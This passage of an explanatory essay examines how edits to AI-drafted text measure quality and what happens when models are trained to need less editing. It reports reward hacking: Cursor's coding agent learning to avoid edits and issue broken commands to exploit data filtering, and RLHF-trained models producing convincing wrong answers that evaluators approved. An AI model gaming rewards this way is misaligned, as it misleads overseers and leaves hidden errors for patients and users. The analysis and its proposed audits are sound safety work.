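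Editors also leave in wording that they would never have chosen. Baumler, Bao and colleagues, in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), asked 81 people to produce texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. Each person wrote two texts unaided. For each of the other four, they supplied the details, a language model wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it to sound like themselves.

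The researchers compared styles using a model trained to recognise texts by the same author. Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style, but they were still closer to the language model's writing than to what the participants had written unaided. Edited texts by different people also resembled each other more than unaided texts did.

The participants didn't seem to notice the gap. They rated the edited texts as no less representative of their style than their own writing, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. The gap may be smaller than measured, because each person wrote the unaided texts for different tasks, and an apology may differ from wedding vows even when the same person writes both. The details were also invented, so participants didn't have to send the texts to a friend.

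Whether the remaining traces of the model are missed faults depends on who is judging. A participant who is happy with the letter would consider them sound text that didn't need editing. A friend who knows how the participant writes might see them as a fault, but the researchers didn't ask any recipients. Either way, the number of edits understates how much the draft differed from what the participant would have written. The same was true of the ophthalmologists, whose replies were far longer when they started from a draft.

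Professional translators are affected as well. *Post-editese: an Exacerbated Translationese* (2019) compared edited machine translations with translations written from scratch in five translation directions, looking for signs of simplification, standardised wording and interference from the source language. The edited translations showed more "translationese", the slightly unnatural language typical of translations. Earlier studies had mostly judged quality by counting errors, and by that standard edited translations did as well as unaided ones or better.

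### Separating the editor from the draft

In their study of highlighted translations, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors in the drafts by, for example, negating statements, changing numbers and corrupting acronyms. Editors who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those who didn't. General quality scores for the edited sentences barely reflected this improvement, because a few serious errors have little effect on an average.

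Planted errors are easy to create, but they measure the detection rate only for errors of the same kind. According to PcMED Project, Biro and colleagues call for more research into which errors language models are likely to make and when. Until we know that, an evaluator could collect real errors from a tool's earlier drafts and plant those. In live medical work, someone would also have to catch any planted errors that the doctor missed.

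Independent review of the final text can find faults that nobody planted. Sarti and colleagues had other translators mark the errors in 148 of the original segments and all their edited versions. This takes a lot of work, but an automatic score may be a poor substitute. In Minder and colleagues' study, COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality, rose by less than one point after editing, while the annotators' quality score rose by 26 points for the experts and 16 for the translators. An evaluator who relied on COMET would have concluded that the editors had barely improved the translations. Human reviewers also miss things, though, so a text that passes review may still contain faults that neither the editor nor the reviewer found.

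Fixed instructions can reduce unnecessary edits. The guidelines in *LangMark* (2025), a dataset of post-edited translations, tell editors to make changes only where necessary, "using as much of the MT output as possible". But people interpret instructions differently. Minder and colleagues gave both groups the same instructions and still found a gap of more than ten points. Fischer and Läubli also told their editors to leave style alone.

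A more reliable approach is to have several people edit each draft. Suppose Ana makes 10 changes to draft A and 16 to draft B, while Ben makes 4 and 10. Both of them make six more changes to B, and Ana makes six more than Ben on either draft. But if Ana edits only A and Ben edits only B, each makes 10 changes, and the drafts look equally good. A statistical model can make the same separation with many editors and drafts:

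edits = overall average + effect of the draft + effect of the editor + leftover variation

The model works only if editors share some drafts, or are at least linked through other editors who do. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a 2026 study of draft letters to cancer patients, had this problem with ratings. Clinicians varied widely in how willing they were to recommend the letters to colleagues, and the study couldn't fully separate their personal thresholds from the quality of the letters. It recommends that more clinicians rate each letter, with more overlap between them.

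Sarti and colleagues had all 12 editors for each language work on the same texts, and later had everyone edit some extra documents without highlights, which gave a baseline for each person. This let them check whether the fast editors were simply careless, and they found no clear relationship between an editor's speed and how much the editing improved the text.

These models correct for differences between editors, but not for mistakes that editors share. If one doctor in ten misses an error, the other nine doctors' edits will show that the draft needed work. In Biro and colleagues' study, at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each error. When that many miss an error, adding more doctors gives a more precise estimate of a score that is still too favourable. If nobody notices the error, the edit logs look the same as those for an error-free draft.

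## What happens when models are trained to be edited less

When an editor misses an error, the draft looks better than it was. If a developer then trains a model on the edit log, the model can learn to make the same error in other drafts, because the accepted draft may serve as an example of good work. How often this happens depends on how the developer turns edits into a training signal.

### Ways to train on edits

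Suppose a model drafts "Use the drops for two weeks" and a doctor changes "two" to "four". *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from the change. The simplest is to train the model to produce the edited text.

A developer can also treat the draft and the edited text as a preference, since the doctor evidently thought the edited version was better. Training then widens this gap, where "old" and "new" refer to the model before and after training:

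gap = log(new ÷ old probability of the edited text) − log(new ÷ old probability of the draft)

The remaining option is to use reinforcement learning with the edit distance as a penalty. The model writes many drafts, and training makes the ones with low penalties more likely. People can't edit all of these drafts, so a second model, trained on past edits, predicts the penalties.

These methods respond differently if the doctor overlooks the error and sends the draft unchanged:

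| Training signal | Effect of the overlooked "two weeks" |
|---|---|
| Edited text as target | The model learns to write "two weeks" |
| Draft and edit as preference | None, because there is no edited version to prefer |
| Edit distance as penalty | The draft gets the best possible score |

Preference training is the least affected by missed errors. If the doctor edits another part of the message but misses "two weeks", the error appears in both versions and mostly cancels out when they are compared. Training on targets passes on errors already in the drafts. Reinforcement learning can add new ones, because the model tries new wordings and an error that doctors tend to overlook scores as well as a correct answer.

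*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) compared the first two methods on corrected machine translations. Training on the edited texts as targets and then on preferences gave the best automatic quality scores. Preference training alone did badly for English to Russian, where the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the sentence. Preference training makes the edited text more likely relative to the unedited one, but that doesn't make the model write either if both are very unlikely to begin with.

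Editors had left 57% of the Russian training sentences unchanged, and Berger and colleagues kept these as targets. This makes sense if the translations were good, but it also meant the model was trained to reproduce any errors the editors had missed.

Preference pairs can be made without people's edits. Seegmiller and colleagues used constructed pairs to bring drafts closer to clinicians' replies. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people marked the passages they disliked and explained why, and the model rewrote those passages one at a time. Training on each small improvement worked better than training on people's choices between whole answers.

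### Learning what a user wants

Much of this work builds on *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), which aims to minimise the total edit distance over a series of writing tasks. Its method, CIPHER, leaves the model itself unchanged. After a user edits the output, a language model writes a short description of the preference that might explain the edit, such as "bullet points". When a similar document comes up, the system adds the stored descriptions to the prompt.

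GPT-4 simulated the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the kind of document, such as bullet points for summaries of Wikipedia pages and emojis for summaries of research papers. Over 200 tasks, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that didn't learn from edits. Another method, which inferred a single preference for all documents from the early edits, increased the total for summaries by 35%. Learning from edits can therefore lead to more editing if the system applies a preference to the wrong kind of document.

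The simulated user returned the text unchanged if it matched the hidden preference. If that preference was for bullet points, a bullet-point summary with a wrong date would have counted as perfect. Three people also edited a small sample of outputs, but they were told to check for the same preferences. The experiment shows that a system can learn someone's style from edits, which saves work, but it doesn't show what happens to factual errors.

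Misra and colleagues used similar tasks and simulated users to compare training methods. The table gives the edit distance for summaries, divided by draft length. "Thorough" users edited the training drafts to satisfy all their preferences, while "partial" users addressed only some preferences in each draft.

| Training method | Edits from thorough users | Edits from partial users |
|---|---|---|
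| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Edited text as target | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Draft and edit as preference | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Training models to copy the edited text worked well only if users had made all the needed edits. This matters because real editors often stop when the text is good enough. Combining the methods helped a great deal with summaries but not consistently with emails. Misra and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning on the edit distance, because it was difficult to implement, so their results don't cover the method most likely to reward errors that editors overlook.

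### When the edits teach the wrong lesson

Training a model on edited outputs can make it worse even when the edits are correct. Jeong and colleagues examined 30,000 clinical notes that an AI product had drafted from recorded consultations. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. If a doctor adds a blood test result from outside those inputs, training on the edited note teaches the model to invent a result when it has none.

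In a test of this, three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts towards the summaries that doctors had written. Training on all the edits brought the models' drafts closer to the doctors' summaries but also led to more claims that the records didn't support. Leaving out edits that had no basis in the records or were matters of personal style kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported claims. The edits were simulated, so the size of the effect may differ with real doctors. Unsupported claims are still dangerous, because an invented blood result can look real to a doctor who doesn't open the patient's record.

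Edits can also go out of date. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) used English–Hindi translations that Amazon's editors had corrected from an older system's drafts. The edited versions still resembled that system's wording. By TER, 55% were closer to the old draft than to a newer model's translation, and only 24% were closer to the newer translation.

When Dhaipule and colleagues trained the newer model to copy the edited versions, its TER against such versions fell from 51.6% to 50.2%, but the share of translations that passed all seven of their quality checks rose by only 1.8 percentage points. Their own method, which trains the model on the difference between draft and edit without having it copy either, raised the pass rate by 14.9 points, although TER worsened to 53.5%. A developer choosing by TER would therefore have picked the method that improved quality less. Nobody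 edited the new translations, so this is another case where comparing a good draft with a single reference gave a misleading score.

### Fewer errors or fewer noticed errors

A developer who has fresh edits from careful people faces a more basic problem. Suppose two models each make four errors per document, and each correction takes 20 seconds. Editors notice 90% of Model A's errors, which are easy to see, but only 30% of Model B's, which read smoothly.

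| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 4 | 4 |
| Errors noticed | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Expected editing time | 72 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Errors left in the final text | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Model B appears to need a third of the work, but its final texts contain seven times as many errors. Editing time here follows a simple rule:

expected editing time = errors × share noticed × seconds per correction

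Halving the number of errors reduces editing time as much as halving the share of errors that editors notice. Training that rewards low editing time therefore doesn't favor accuracy, and the model will tend to change in whichever way is easier. If it already has the relevant facts, getting them right may be easier than wording mistakes so that editors miss them. A model without those facts may be unable to become more accurate, but it can still learn to sound more confident.

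### Easy to check, easy to repair, or only finished-looking

Some drafts that take less time to edit are better drafts, because they are easier to check or repair. For example, a doctor could quickly check the instruction "Use the drops for four weeks" if it linked to the line in the patient's record that gives the prescription. A draft is easy to repair if correcting an error takes little work once the editor has found it. If the draft states the duration only once, in its own sentence, the doctor can correct it with one change instead of three. Good grammar and a confident tone can make a draft look finished, but they don't help the doctor find out whether four weeks is right.

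Measuring editing time favours text that is easy to correct, but it can penalise text that is easy to check, because editors find more errors to fix. Suppose Model B starts linking its claims to the record. Checking now takes 30 seconds instead of 60, and editors notice 90% of errors instead of 30%. Editing time rises from 24 seconds to 72, and total time rises from 84 seconds to 102. The final text has 0.4 errors instead of 2.8, but a developer who judged the model only by time would remove the links.

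Planted errors can help tell these drafts apart. If editing time falls and editors catch as many planted errors as before, the drafts have probably improved. If they catch fewer, the drafts may only look more finished, or the editors may have become less careful.

### Saying less

A model can also reduce editing by writing vaguely, which gives the editor less to correct. "Use the drops as directed" is harder to fault than "Use the drops for two weeks" because it gives no duration that could be wrong. The vague sentence is right if the model has no access to the prescription. But if the model does have access and still leaves out the duration, the patient may have to send another message to ask how long to use the drops.

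Short answers are often good, like the ophthalmologist's "no" to the question about swimming. But a model can also shorten an answer by leaving out something the patient needs, and editors often miss omissions.

How a developer counts edits affects which of these changes training rewards. Counting total edits favours short drafts. Dividing that count by the draft's length, as Misra and colleagues do, favours padding that the user doesn't bother to delete.

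Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has documented two attempts to train on users' reactions. One concerns Tab, which suggests code as the programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

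0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest reward by making no suggestion whenever the chance is below 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones. That saves reading time, as long as the accepted code was as good as before, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure.

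The other case, described by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, went less smoothly. Cursor trained its coding agent on users' responses, and part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made to their code. The agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. If the developers hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward, the agent's rate of editing would have dropped steeply.

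The agent also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers had been discarding examples with broken commands from the training data. Discarding them is the same selection error as leaving abandoned drafts out of a study, except that here the model learned to exploit it.

Cursor's account gives no figures for how common either habit became, but it is good evidence that training on real users' reactions can teach a model to avoid a penalty by doing less. Neither habit involved hiding errors in work that looked complete. The closest evidence on such hiding comes from training on ratings.

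### Evidence from training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, using automatic stand-ins for human judgment to provide the rewards. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten for each program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF.

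People approved more of the trained models' work, but it was hardly more accurate. The table shows how often they approved incorrect work.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

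In the first row, the share of wrong answers that people rejected fell from 59% to 35%, a shift from something like Model A towards Model B. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't being lazy.

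That last figure suggests one advantage of measuring time. Unreadable code takes longer to check, so a penalty on total time, unlike one on edit distance, would have discouraged it a little.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the training set-up. The software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories. Training could therefore reward an argument for being persuasive but had almost no way to reward it for being correct.

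Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model and their other changes but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it still didn't fall. They did not repeat the test with human judges or retrain the programming model. But they point out that Wen and colleagues' software also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

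Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and people with little time can't check every answer against a long document.

Given this criticism, the original figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But both kinds of information missing from that experiment can also be missing when people edit drafts. Doctors may approve a reply without opening the record, much as the reward model judged answers without the story. The additions in Jeong and colleagues' clinical notes show that a drafting model often lacks facts the doctor has. Training on edits should therefore be safest when the model has the facts and the editor checks them, and most likely to produce convincing errors when neither is true.

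Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say it has already appeared in real products whose developers trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. Ordinary edits are also a form of user feedback.

Nobody seems to have shown the same effect for training on edits. To do so, researchers would have to train a model to reduce people's editing and then count the errors those people miss. Gao and Misra's teams mostly used simulated editors that looked for style, and Cursor reports no count of missed errors. The shift from Model A to Model B is therefore a prediction. It would be wrong if independent experts found that editors caught the same share of errors in drafts from before and after training.

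### Are edits harder to fake than approval?

A defender of edit-based training could reply that editing takes more work than clicking to approve. Berger and colleagues argue that edits are reliable preferences "by construction", because the editor has to write the better text rather than choose between two plausible ones. Misra and colleagues add that users edit for their own purposes and so have a stake in the result. Similarly, Cursor's developers say that real users of their coding agent are less forgiving than a benchmark, and that each attempt by the agent to cheat becomes a kind of bug report.

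There is good reason to trust the edits people make. If a doctor changes "two weeks" to "four weeks", "four weeks" is probably right. But a penalty on editing rewards a model whenever people leave its text unchanged. Leaving a sentence alone takes even less work than clicking "approve", so an unedited sentence may contain an error that nobody noticed.

People still miss errors when they have a stake in catching them. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $3 for a correct judgment about an answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one, but the evaluators still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, doctors who would be responsible for such messages in real life missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

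The reply is more convincing for code. A programmer who accepts a faulty change may see the program crash within minutes and complain to the agent, and Cursor usually gets a response within an hour. With a translated contract or a message to a patient, someone else suffers from the mistake, and the editor may never hear about it. A low edit rate is therefore hardest to fake when the editor also uses the result and faults show up quickly.

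### Safeguards

The most direct remedy is to penalise the errors that editors leave behind. An independent auditor checks some of the final texts, and each error found adds to the model's penalty. In the example, Model A's penalty becomes 72 + 0.4c seconds and Model B's becomes 24 + 2.8c seconds, where c is the penalty for each remaining error. The two are equal when c is 20 seconds, the time a correction takes. If c is higher, a model is penalised more for an error the editor misses than for one the editor corrects.

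Audits cover only a sample and miss some errors, so the penalty has to be larger. If auditors check 5% of documents and find 80% of the remaining errors there, they find 4% of all remaining errors. The penalty for each error they find must then exceed 20 ÷ 0.04 = 500 seconds. Even that penalty becomes too small if the model's errors also become harder for auditors to notice. If the auditors' detection rate fell to 20%, the expected penalty would be 5 seconds per remaining error, and the model would again gain by hiding errors. The auditor therefore needs information the editor didn't use, such as the patient's full record.

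Collecting more detailed edit logs is no substitute for checking correctness independently. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker scores the answers. It argues that if the training record contains no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts, no analysis of the record can separate right answers from wrong ones the checker accepted. The same should apply when the checker is an editor. Keystrokes and pauses might show that an editor was rushing, but they would not show that the "two weeks" the editor left in a draft should have been "four weeks".

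Later outcomes can supply some of the missing information, if the developer chooses them well. In one comparison, Cursor found that its agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent dissatisfied messages 3.13% less often. But faulty code also stays in place until somebody notices the fault. A program crash or a pharmacist's query is better evidence, because it can reveal an error that the editor overlooked. The drawback is that such evidence can take longer to arrive. Cursor can release a new version of its agent every five hours, while a mistake about four weeks of eye drops may go unnoticed for a month.

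Developers can also keep some measures out of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a publicly used chat model, reports that the model's developers considered training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings. They found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, but seldom for an early clarifying question. Training on the ratings would have discouraged such questions, whereas Cursor's reward encouraged too many. The developers decided to use the ratings only to help rank candidate answers, which still favours answers that attract a thumbs-up, but less strongly than reinforcement learning would.

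A measure kept out of training should report accuracy separately from style. After training, the share of Dhaipule and colleagues' Hindi translations that passed all of the professional translators' checks rose by 13.8 percentage points, but the share that passed the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points. Most of the new accuracy errors were minor, such as words left in English. A developer who looked only at the overall pass rate would have missed these errors.

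The conditions of editing also need to stay the same. A company can lower its edit count without changing the model by telling editors to look for the shortest correction, as Snover and colleagues told theirs. A test kept out of training also loses its independence if developers use it too often. If they produce several versions a day and release whichever passes, they select for flaws the test misses, so the auditors need new test cases.
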